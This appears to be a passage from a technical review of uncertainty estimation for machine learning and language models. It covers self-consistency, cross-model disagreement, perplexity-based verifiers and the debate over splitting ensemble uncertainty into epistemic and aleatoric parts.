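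Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small predictor to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal state. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the sampling but uses a Bayesian estimate to greatly reduce the computation.

### A model that repeats its mistake

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" all ten times, its semantic entropy is zero even though every answer is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. This limitation matters more when a model's confident answers are often wrong.

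*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer, in the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

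Self-consistency was positively related to correctness for every combination of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model was wrong in 52% of all GPQA cases, so accepting only the answers with high agreement would barely have reduced its error rate. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when asked to reason step by step, was wrong in 42% of all cases but 28% of those with high agreement.

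GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than mini's did, but they were no more accurate. The students' runs did not record the exact model versions, so Ding repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Both models answered 48% correctly, but average self-consistency was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini. Training after pretraining may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making it more likely to be right, though Ding did not test this explanation. A small exploratory check found similar overconfidence in Claude models up to Opus 4.7.

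### Adding answers from other models

Answers from other models can expose a mistake that one model repeats, if the others don't make it too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Foundation Models via Ensembles*, an early study of this idea, found that on string, arithmetic and question-answering tasks, ensemble disagreement predicted uncertainty better than a single model's likelihood.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both comparisons. They convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the lists are. This gives three scores:

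own variation = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models

cross-model term = total − own variation

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. If a model always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the variation among its own answers is 0. If half the comparison models' answers are "Canberra" and half are "Sydney", the total is 0.5, all from the cross-model term. If all their answers are "Sydney", the total is 0, so the measure doesn't detect the mistake.

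Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten datasets. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of samples. A larger language model judged whether the answers were correct. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models.

| Dataset | Own variation | Cross-model term | Total |
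|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The cross-model term is often a weak score on its own, but adding it improved the average on every dataset. It was most useful when the model's own answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers with the least such variation, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model terms than the right ones.

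Some of the gains are based on little data. The experiments used 100 questions per dataset. Each model answered 93% to 97% of the CoQA questions correctly, so its AUROC there depends on three to seven wrong answers. The HotpotQA gain is better supported, because each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers.

Weaker models can also make a stronger model's score worse. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, where its AUROC fell from 0.727 for its own variation to 0.626 for the total. The other models probably often disagreed with it because they were wrong. Open-ended tasks such as summarization cause a related problem, since several quite different answers can all be good. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term worked best on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right.

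Taking more samples from one model doesn't seem to be a substitute for sampling several models. On TriviaQA, 20 samples from a single model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the study's results vary. For Llama with two samples from each model, the total has an AUROC of 0.87 in this comparison but 0.78 in the main results.

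The method needs only text, so it also works with models available only through an online service. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is not much better than guessing, and both models are now old.

### Measuring a second model's surprise

A second model can also check an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model, the generator, write an answer, which a verifier then reads once along with the question. For each token of the answer, the verifier's output includes the probability it would have given that token. Cross-model perplexity is high if these probabilities are low:

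cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and the sum runs over those tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the product of the probabilities is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. If both tokens had a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1, the lowest possible value.

The same reading also gives cross-model entropy, which is the entropy of the verifier's prediction at each token, averaged over the answer. Suppose a generator answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and that each year is a single token. A verifier that favours 1941, giving it a probability of 0.98 and 1942 a probability of 0.02, has a perplexity of 50 on the year and an entropy of only 0.10 nats. A verifier that favours no year and spreads its probability evenly over 50 of them,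 including 1942, has the same perplexity but an entropy of 3.91 nats.

Gorbett and Jana used seven models with 0.27 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the generator's own predictions. Its AUROC was higher in 12 of the pairs.

On TriviaQA, the generator's own entropy often did better than cross-model perplexity. Gorbett and Jana tested model pairs with and without a supporting passage, and entropy had the higher AUROC in 17 of the 29 pairs across both versions. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B with Qwen-7B as verifier. Given the passages, the two models were almost equally accurate, but cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy had 0.85. Gorbett and Jana suggest that the signal disappears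 when the verifier lacks the same knowledge as the generator. Perplexity can also be high merely because the verifier would have worded a correct answer differently.

On MMLU, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was almost unrelated to the difference in accuracy between the verifier and the generator (ρ = 0.12, p = 0.71). The best pair was OLMo-7B checked by Qwen-7B, two models of about the same size. On TriviaQA with passages, a larger difference in accuracy went with a higher AUROC (ρ = 0.63, p = 0.03).

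Gorbett and Jana conclude that a different model of similar size is a sufficient verifier for multiple-choice knowledge questions. Their results also suggest that the verifier has to be good at the task. The AUROC was at least 0.69 in the 11 MMLU pairs where the verifier was Qwen-7B or Llama-3-8B, which answered 72% and 62% of the questions correctly. It was at most 0.58 in the other four pairs, where the verifier answered 42% to 56% correctly. No pair had a verifier less accurate than its generator, so the experiments didn't test whether a weaker model can check a stronger one.

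### What each method costs

A model can read an answer much faster than it can write one, because it can read all the tokens at once. The table below gives Gorbett and Jana's mean AUROCs for pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points.

| Score | Extra work per question | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's own entropy | None | 0.586 | 0.719 | 0.774 | 0.584 |
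| Verifier's reply when asked if the answer is correct | One reading | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Cross-model perplexity | One reading | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | One reading | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Whether the verifier's own answer differs | One written answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten written answers and the grouping | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

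Having the verifier answer the question and comparing the two answers scored higher than cross-model perplexity on all four tasks. On MMLU this takes hardly any more computation, because the answer is a single letter. The largest difference is on GSM8K, where an answer with its reasoning can be up to 256 tokens long, so generating a second one takes a relatively large amount of computation. But if the verifier is the more accurate model and has already answered, the user could use its answer instead.

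Cross-model perplexity makes most sense for deciding which questions the larger of two models should answer. The small model answers every question, the larger model reads the answers, and it writes a new answer only where the perplexity is high. Gorbett and Jana measure how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closes, averaged over every possible share of questions sent to the larger model. Choosing those questions at random would score 0.5. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity scored 0.80 and the small model's own entropy scored 0.55. On GSM8K the advantage was much smaller, 0.63 against 0.58.

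Comparing several models also requires loading each one, which takes time. In the TriviaQA tests by Hamidieh and colleagues, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds on a single graphics processor. Two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds on the same processor, or about 78 seconds on five processors in parallel.

### Frontier models and long tasks

*AcuityBench* (2026) compared newer models' judgements of how urgently patients need care with those of clinical experts. It pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled answers were closer to the experts' distribution than those of any single model, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.191 compared with an average of 0.270 for the individual models. However, the pooled answers leaned towards rating cases as more urgent and were still far more certain than the experts' answers, so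 a clinician who took the models' agreement to mean that a case was clear-cut would often have been misled.

Agents carry out a task in many steps, so researchers can compare the steps as well as the final answers. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents based on four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. When the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When they followed at least four, it was 41% to 65%. This difference remained after Mehta controlled for task difficulty, and measures of consistency predicted failures with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78. Answering only when three runs agreed gave an accuracy of 87% to 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

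Mehta compared complete runs, so any warning of failure came after the whole run had been paid for. An earlier warning would be more useful on long tasks, where every extra step costs money. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested three families of uncertainty measures on agents doing long research tasks and found that uncertainty at intermediate steps was of limited use for predicting failure.

*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) is more optimistic and reports that its method, RUPA, detects failures earlier than existing methods do. RUPA maps which steps depend on which earlier ones and passes uncertainty along those links, so a doubtful search result also raises the uncertainty of later steps that use it. Both findings could hold if the warning signs are too weak to see in any single step but show up as uncertainty builds across connected steps.

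## Whether disagreement separates missing knowledge from noise

An agent that doubts a search result can search again, but this helps only if the missing information exists somewhere. Ensemble disagreement would be more useful if it could distinguish missing knowledge from randomness that no search can remove.

Many researchers think ensemble disagreement can separate missing knowledge from noise. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction equals the average entropy of its members' predictions plus the mutual-information measure of disagreement. On the standard reading, the average entropy is the aleatoric uncertainty (noise) and the mutual information is the epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge). *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning for this. Someone who knew which model was right would have no epistemic uncertainty, so the entropy of that model's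 prediction would be purely aleatoric. Nobody knows which model is right, so the usual method averages the entropy over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each is. The rest of the total entropy then comes from not knowing which model is right.

Suppose a bent coin lands on one side nine times in ten, but nobody knows which side. Half the members of a suitable ensemble predict heads with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1. The averaged prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats and each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information, which is the difference between them, is 0.368. If someone tosses the coin once and gets heads, nine members in ten should now favour heads. The averaged prediction becomes 0.82 and the mutual information falls to 0.146. With many more tosses, the mutual information approaches zero, while the average entropy of the members'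 predictions stays at 0.325.

The split works here because the share of members supporting each candidate matches that candidate's probability given the data. Together, these probabilities form the posterior. Computing it requires a prior, which gives each candidate's probability before any data arrive, and the candidates have to include the truth. Training networks from different seeds doesn't guarantee a sample from the posterior. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) points out that even a perfect sampler would give only a rough estimate with the usual five to ten members, because it would often miss unlikely candidates.

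The main practical use of separating missing knowledge from noise is deciding where to collect data, as in query by committee. An input for which every member predicts 50/50 has high total entropy, but labelling it wouldn't help decide between the members. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) defends mutual information for this purpose, as long as the training procedure responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way.

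### Conflict and ignorance

Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information behaves oddly even when the members represent someone's beliefs perfectly. They compare two states of belief, which can be illustrated with a coin. One person thinks every possible bias is equally likely, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance. Another knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks the two are equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 0.5, so each has a total uncertainty of 1 bit. But the mutual information is only 0.28 bits for the first person and 1 bit, the maximum, for the second, who knows much more about the coin.

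Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidates rather than ignorance. Mutual information also depends on where the candidates lie, even when the range is equally wide. It is 0.04 bits if the bias could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.08 bits if the bias could be anything from 0.45 to 0.85.

Mutual information correctly ranks the two coins for someone choosing which to toss next. One toss reveals everything about the coin with two identical sides but very little about the coin of unknown bias, so the first is the better choice. The same ranking would mislead someone who wanted to know how much was left to learn about each coin, because estimating the unknown bias accurately would take many tosses.

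The average entropy of the members has a more serious problem as a measure of noise. The ignorant person doesn't know how random the coin is, so the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. Averaging over the candidates gives 0.72 bits, but this figure mostly reflects the person's assumptions. Wimmer and colleagues argue that before any learning, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal and total uncertainty is the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, then aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even if the outcome is very noisy.

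They tested the split by training ten networks on different fractions of the CIFAR-10 images. In the results below, 1 is the largest possible total.

| Share of training images | Total | Average member entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.943 | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 10% | 0.307 | 0.155 | 0.152 |
| 100% | 0.119 | 0.048 | 0.071 |

With only 1% of the images, most of the average entropy came from lack of training, since the full training set removed 93% of it and the photographs were no clearer than before. Taken literally, the split would have classed all of this entropy, three quarters of the total uncertainty, as noise that no further data could remove.

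The average entropy does rise with real noise. When Wimmer and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to about 3 × 3 pixels, it rose from 0.005 to 0.529, while mutual information rose only from 0.003 to 0.012. A high average entropy can therefore mean either that the inputs are ambiguous or that the networks were trained on too little data.

The split also depends on how the ensemble members are made. A Laplace approximation trains one network and draws further versions of it from a Gaussian distribution around its weights. With 1% of the digit images, 99% of the uncertainty from ten such versions was classed as missing knowledge, compared with 34% for ten separately trained networks. The total uncertainty of the separately trained networks was also only about a fifteenth as large.

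### Larger models that disagree less

Regrouping the same networks can change an ensemble's disagreement, which shouldn't happen if disagreement measured missing knowledge. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 12 pairs up to 2 groups of twelve, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one ensemble member. As the groups grew, the mutual information used to measure their disagreement shrank and became slightly worse at distinguishing photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

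Averaging reduces the disagreement between groups. If the members' predictions are independent and have the same variance, the averages of groups of twelve have a twelfth of that variance. Members within each group still disagree, but a comparison of group averages misses this. Some of the drop in this experiment must also come from the falling number of groups, since small ensembles underestimate disagreement. Kirsch's simpler test on a noisy sine curve avoids this problem by always using ten groups. Disagreement between the groups again fell as they grew from 1 to 64 networks, even far from the four training points.

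Kirsch suspects that something similar happens inside large networks, which may average over many internal parts. He trained ensembles of ten small digit classifiers with hidden layers of different widths. As the layers widened, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information, which measures disagreement, fell on both familiar digits and pictures of clothing. It still distinguished the two, slightly better than before. Kirsch cites similar experiments by other researchers in which mutual information distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images much less well on CIFAR-10 as networks widened.

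He presents internal averaging as a hypothesis. Wider networks might, for example, agree more because they find more similar solutions. In either case, low disagreement among large models can't be compared directly with higher disagreement among small ones. The same difficulty arises with the Pythia language models, where the large models disagreed less than the small ones in absolute terms but more in proportion to their avoidable loss.

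### One member or the whole ensemble

Whether disagreement counts as epistemic also depends on what the user plans to do with the models, according to Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. They start from the loss a model would expect if outcomes followed its own predictions but the true probabilities determined the penalty. For log loss, the average over the members has three parts:

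expected loss = distance of the pooled prediction from the truth + mutual information + average member entropy

Suppose the bent coin lands heads with probability 0.9, while half the members predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The pooled prediction of 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.511 nats from the truth. Adding the mutual information of 0.368 and the average entropy of 0.325 gives 1.204 nats.

If the user will deploy one member chosen at random, 0.368 of the expected loss comes from not knowing which member it will be, so Alamri and colleagues count it as epistemic. If the user will deploy the pooled prediction, that uncertainty disappears. The expected loss is still 1.204, but it has only two parts, the distance from the truth and the pooled prediction's entropy of 0.693. That entropy includes the 0.368, and researchers would conventionally call all of it aleatoric. In an analysis of how the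 ensemble depends on its training data, the same disagreement also appears with a minus sign, as useful diversity.

Alamri and colleagues use this approach to explain why the literature contains so many measures. Replacing log loss with squared error, for example, changes the measure from mutual information to variance. In their view, each measure follows from a choice of loss, so the measures don't need to be defended as rival definitions of uncertainty.

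This describes risk well, but it doesn't determine what the user knows. Pooling the forecasts for the bent coin doesn't reveal which side it favours, and one toss would be as informative as before. The mutual information is therefore still worth calculating when deciding whether to collect data, even if the pooled prediction is being used.

### Uncertainty that more of the same data can't remove

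Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by mutual information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses a small prediction problem. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and the bit never changes. There are two possible inputs, A and B. The label for A is a new fair coin toss every time, whatever the hidden bit is. The label for B always equals the hidden bit. All the training examples have input A, and the task is to predict the label for B.

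A million examples of A give no information about the hidden bit, so the best prediction for B stays at 50/50 and the total uncertainty stays at 0.693 nats. All of this uncertainty is mutual information, because someone who knew the bit would know the label. It therefore counts as entirely epistemic by the usual measure, but not by the usual definition, because no number of further examples of A reduces it. It can't be aleatoric either, since a single label for B removes it.

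A drug trial that enrols only adults may be close to this case. Enrolling another thousand adults could do very little to reduce uncertainty about the drug's effect on children, while a small study of children might resolve it.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden cause.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source.
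- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only with data from a different source.

Mutual information adds the two epistemic kinds together. A high value therefore doesn't show whether the user needs more data or different data.

Young accepts that the contradiction disappears if "reducible" means reducible by some data, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. He also argues that common practice relies on the stricter meaning, for example when researchers validate an uncertainty estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. His criticism has less force against systems that can request a label for the disputed input itself. In his example, such a system would request a label for B, and one label would be enough.

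In a noisier version of the problem, the label for B equals the hidden bit only 90% of the time. The mutual information is then 0.368 nats, the same as for the bent coin. Young proves that k labels for B reduce it to at most 0.6^k nats, so ten labels leave at most 0.006 nats, while labels for A still do not reduce it.

The uncertainty can also persist when B is rare in the training data rather than completely absent. Enough training data will eventually remove it, but that can take many examples. If one example in a thousand has input B, then by Young's bound at least a quarter of the original 0.368 nats remains after 780 examples.

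New data can even increase the mutual information. Young shows that the reduction from a new observation is

reduction = information about the hidden cause − information about the hidden cause for someone who already knows the answer

Suppose two people each toss a fair coin and hide the result, and the task is to predict the second coin. The first coin is the hidden cause. Knowing it wouldn't help, so the mutual information is zero and all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. Then someone reveals that the coins match. This gives no information about the first coin by itself, but anyone who already knew the second coin would now know the first. The reduction in epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0 − 0.693 nats, which is an increase. The second coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, but all the uncertainty about it is now epistemic.

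Young also tested a problem with continuous inputs, where the training data again couldn't distinguish two possible models. The mutual information rose less, from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, as the number of examples increased from 2 to 32.

### How training can remove the disagreement

The argument so far concerns an ideal reasoner. Young also finds two situations in which disagreement between trained networks doesn't match the ideal value.

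In the noisy version of the problem, half the members of an ensemble sampled from the posterior would predict 0.9 for B and half would predict 0.1, which gives the correct mutual information of 0.368 nats. But each network is trained to make the best prediction it can, which is 0.5 without the hidden bit. Young's collapse theorem shows that if training has a single best solution and every member gets closer to it as training continues, their disagreement approaches zero, however many members there are. The true mutual information doesn't change, because it depends on the problem and not on the networks.

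To test this, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a long series of randomly generated tasks. Each task had its own hidden bit, and the networks learned from the answers for B across all the tasks. Average disagreement was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value was 0.368 throughout. The early disagreement came from the random initial weights, not from the hidden bit.

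The trained networks' forecast of 0.5 is the best possible one here, and their total uncertainty of about 0.693 nats is also right. The mistake is in the split, which attributes almost all of that uncertainty to noise when more than half comes from missing knowledge. A calibration test wouldn't detect this, because the forecast is calibrated.

This kind of training is closer to training a model on many tasks so that it can handle a new one from a few examples. The members of an ordinary deep ensemble train on one fixed dataset, so the theorem doesn't predict that every well-trained deep ensemble will stop disagreeing.

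### Disagreement left over from the initial weights

Many settings of the weights may fit a fixed dataset equally well. Young studies the simplest such case, a linear model with more weights than training examples and no noise in the labels.

Suppose the model has two weights, one for each of two features, and the second feature is zero in every training example. Training adjusts the first weight until it fits the data, but the second has no effect on the loss and keeps its initial random value. For a new input whose second feature is 3, the predictions therefore differ by three times the differences in that initial value. In general,

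variance of the predictions = α² × d²

Here α is the standard deviation of the initial weights, and d is the length of the part of the new input that lies in directions missing from the training data. In the example d is 3, so the variance is 9 when α is 1. Doubling α raises the variance to 36, although the data and the fit to them stay the same.

To compare this with the true uncertainty, Young supposes that the correct weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The posterior variance is then τ² × d². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times as large, so it is correct only if α happens to equal τ. In an experiment with 60 weights and 20 examples, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

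Young concludes that disagreement reflects the training procedure and not the epistemic uncertainty. This is right about the size of the disagreement, but too strong about how it ranks inputs. Both formulas contain d², so in this case the inputs with the most disagreement also have the most true uncertainty, and dividing by a single constant would correct every value. The ranking could fail if the correct weights varied more in some directions than in others, because the initial weights don't reflect that variation.

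### How far the argument reaches

Young's contradiction needs only one counterexample, so it doesn't matter that the example is artificial. But the importance of the results about trained networks depends on how closely real ensembles resemble the two extreme cases. Young says practical ensembles fall somewhere between them, and his experiments use only tiny synthetic problems, so they don't show how wrong the split is for an image classifier or a language model. The CIFAR-10 results of Wimmer and colleagues are better evidence on that question, and they also show missing knowledge being counted as noise.

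Osband and colleagues (2018), whom Young cites, make ensembles behave more like posterior samples by using randomised prior functions. Each member starts from a random function drawn from the prior, and training keeps it close to that function except where the data require a change. In the linear example, this means setting α equal to τ. In the hidden-bit problem, members would start with different values of the bit and, with no data to change this, would keep disagreeing about B.

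The method needs a sensible prior, which is hard to choose for the millions of weights in a neural network. Someone would also have to realise that B might depend on something that A doesn't reveal. Even perfect posterior samples wouldn't resolve the contradiction between the definition and the measure, because their disagreement about B wouldn't show that more examples of A are useless.

Young proposes a test for that last problem. If the training data contains no information about the hidden cause, mutual information can't fall as examples accumulate, so a significant fall shows that more of the same data helps. The test gave the right result in all 20 trials, ten with uninformative data and ten with informative data. However, a flat curve doesn't prove that more data is useless, since the fall may be slow. The test also requires the exact mutual information, which is available only when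 the researcher knows all the candidate models.

### El Niño in a warmer climate

In practice the split can still be informative. McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks each to forecast El Niño up to two years ahead in simulations from a climate model. One ensemble learned from the simulated years 1850–1949, another from 1850–2024 and the third from 1850–2098.

In tests on 1850–1949, the variance between ensemble members and the average member entropy both behaved largely as the standard reading predicts. The variance was lower for the ensembles with more training data. The average entropy was similar for all three ensembles and rose for forecasts that ran through the northern spring, when El Niño is known to be hard to predict.

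When the ensembles were then tested on the simulated future, their forecasts got worse from about 2040 and their disagreement rose. Both changes were larger for the two ensembles that had not been trained on the future climate. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions fell slightly, which means the networks became more confident as they became less accurate. A user who relied on that entropy alone would have missed the loss of accuracy.

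This differs from the image experiments of Abe and colleagues, in which disagreement added almost nothing to what the members' own uncertainty showed. McAfee and Barnes found a moderate correlation between disagreement and the members' own uncertainty for short forecasts, but it weakened and then became negative for longer ones. Long-range forecasts are very uncertain even in a familiar climate, so a change in climate may have little effect on the members' own probabilities.

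Disagreement was still a poor guide to the size of the errors. It rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific was in at the start of a forecast, but accuracy fell most for forecasts starting from La Niña, the cool phase. McAfee and Barnes add that disagreement can't reveal a change in how the climate responds to given conditions if the conditions look the same. Their results support using disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar conditions but don't show that its value equals the amount of missing knowledge.

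### Adjusting the two parts separately

If the amount of disagreement depends on arbitrary training choices, one option is to correct it after training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that engineers usually choose settings such as batch size and learning rate without considering how they affect the variation between members, so there is no reason to expect the right amount of variation. The members may also be too cautious individually yet agree too closely. Making the pooled prediction more or less confident overall would then fix one problem and worsen the other.

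JUCAL uses two constants. It works on the raw scores that each network converts into probabilities:

adjusted score = (mean score + c₂ × (member's score − mean score)) / c₁

Raising c₁ makes every member less confident, and raising c₂ moves the members further apart. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the one that gives the pooled prediction the lowest log loss on held-out labelled examples.

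Suppose two members give an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and on another question both give 0.75. The pooled prediction is 0.75 in both cases, so ordinary temperature scaling would change both by the same amount. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the first pair becomes about 0.96 and 0.38, and their average falls to 0.67. The second pair stays at 0.75 because the members don't differ.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of fine-tuned language models for six text-classification tasks, using both a full training set and one a tenth of the size for each task. JUCAL reduced log loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 models with ordinary temperature scaling. The improvement suggests that the two parts of the uncertainty need different corrections, and this need would be hard to explain if disagreement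 were only noise from training.

After calibration, the split also changed with more training data much as the standard reading predicts. With ten times as much data, the epistemic part shrank on all six tasks for ensembles of 50 and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric part usually showed no consistent trend, whereas the average entropy in the CIFAR-10 experiment fell steeply. Calibration may not fully explain this difference, because these models had already learned a great deal from pretraining.

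JUCAL can enlarge differences between members but can't create them. If every member gives the same prediction for an input, changing c₂ has no effect for that input. The method also sets its constants using labelled examples that resemble the training data. Heiss and colleagues say that more research is needed before anyone can use the size of the epistemic part to estimate how much new data would help.

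## Errors that all members share

When every member makes the same mistake, disagreement doesn't reveal it, and JUCAL has no differences between members to enlarge. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a language model's loss to estimate how much of its error is shared in this way.

A model's avoidable loss is what remains after subtracting the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. Pooling the members' predictions removes part of the average member's avoidable loss and leaves the rest:

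average member loss − unavoidable loss = (average member loss − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − unavoidable loss)

The pooled loss cancels on the right-hand side, so the equation always holds. With geometric pooling, the first bracket is the geometric spread, which anyone can compute from the members' predictions alone. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this spread the visible part of the avoidable loss. They call the second bracket the invisible part, because computing it requires the right answers and an estimate of the unavoidable loss.

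Suppose the average member loss is 2.5, the pooled loss is 2.4 and the unavoidable loss is 2.0. The average member's avoidable loss is then 0.5, and disagreement accounts for 0.1 of this, or 20%. Using disagreement as a measure of all the avoidable loss would underestimate that loss by a factor of five.

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong because the whole family of models is too simple. If an engineer fits a straight line to each of ten large samples from the same curve, the lines nearly coincide but miss the curve in the same places. Language models of a given size may similarly be unable to represent some patterns in text. Gaps in the training data and flaws in the training procedure can also affect every member.

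A model that has the right information can still incur avoidable loss if its probabilities are badly calibrated. To check for this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues adjusted models' probabilities and measured the improvement on other text. The loss fell by less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss for the character-level models they trained, and by less than 0.34% of the total loss for 45 public models. A better adjustment might have reduced the loss further, but miscalibration seems to explain little of the avoidable loss.

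### Larger models and the visible share

Both parts of the avoidable loss shrink as models grow. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to each:

part of the loss = constant × N^(−exponent)

N is the number of parameters, and a larger exponent means a faster fall. The Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi ensembles contain models that differ only in seed. C4 and Dolma are text collections used to train DataDecide models. Each Qwen ensemble pairs a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size.

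| Models | Exponent of the visible part | Exponent of the invisible part | Projected visible share at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 | 33% (17–42%) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 | 13% (11–14%) |

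The Qwen exponents imply that a model with ten times as many parameters has 24% less disagreement and 47% less invisible loss. If disagreement accounted for 15% of the avoidable loss in the smaller model, it would account for about 20% in the larger one. Disagreement can therefore be lower among large models, as Kirsch also found, while accounting for a larger share of their avoidable loss. But even the highest projected share leaves two thirds of the avoidable loss invisible.

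The main weakness of these estimates is that nobody knows the unavoidable loss of real text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose the value that made their power laws fit best, 0.317 nats per byte, and considered values from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss of any model they tested, since the unavoidable loss can't be higher. The ranges in the table reflect this uncertainty but not the uncertainty in the exponents. For example, including the two smallest Pythia model sizes lowers Pythia's visible exponent from 0.200 to 0.138.

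The direction of the trend is more certain than the percentages. In a related analysis, the visible share grew with model size in every public family as long as the unavoidable loss was at least 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the family. The share would shrink in every family if the unavoidable loss were zero, but that would require perfectly predictable text. The projections to a trillion parameters are riskier, because the largest models in these fits have about 15 billion.

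The shape of the curve is also uncertain. A single power law for the total avoidable loss fits the existing models about as well as a separate power law for each part. But under the single power law, disagreement would eventually exceed the total avoidable loss, which is impossible because disagreement is part of that loss.

Disagreement may fall slowly because it persists on difficult text. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the same tokens across Pythia sizes, disagreement fell quickly with size on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones. Training the character-level models on more than 25 bytes of text per parameter hardly changed disagreement. Giving the public models more than about 16 tokens of preceding text usually had little effect.

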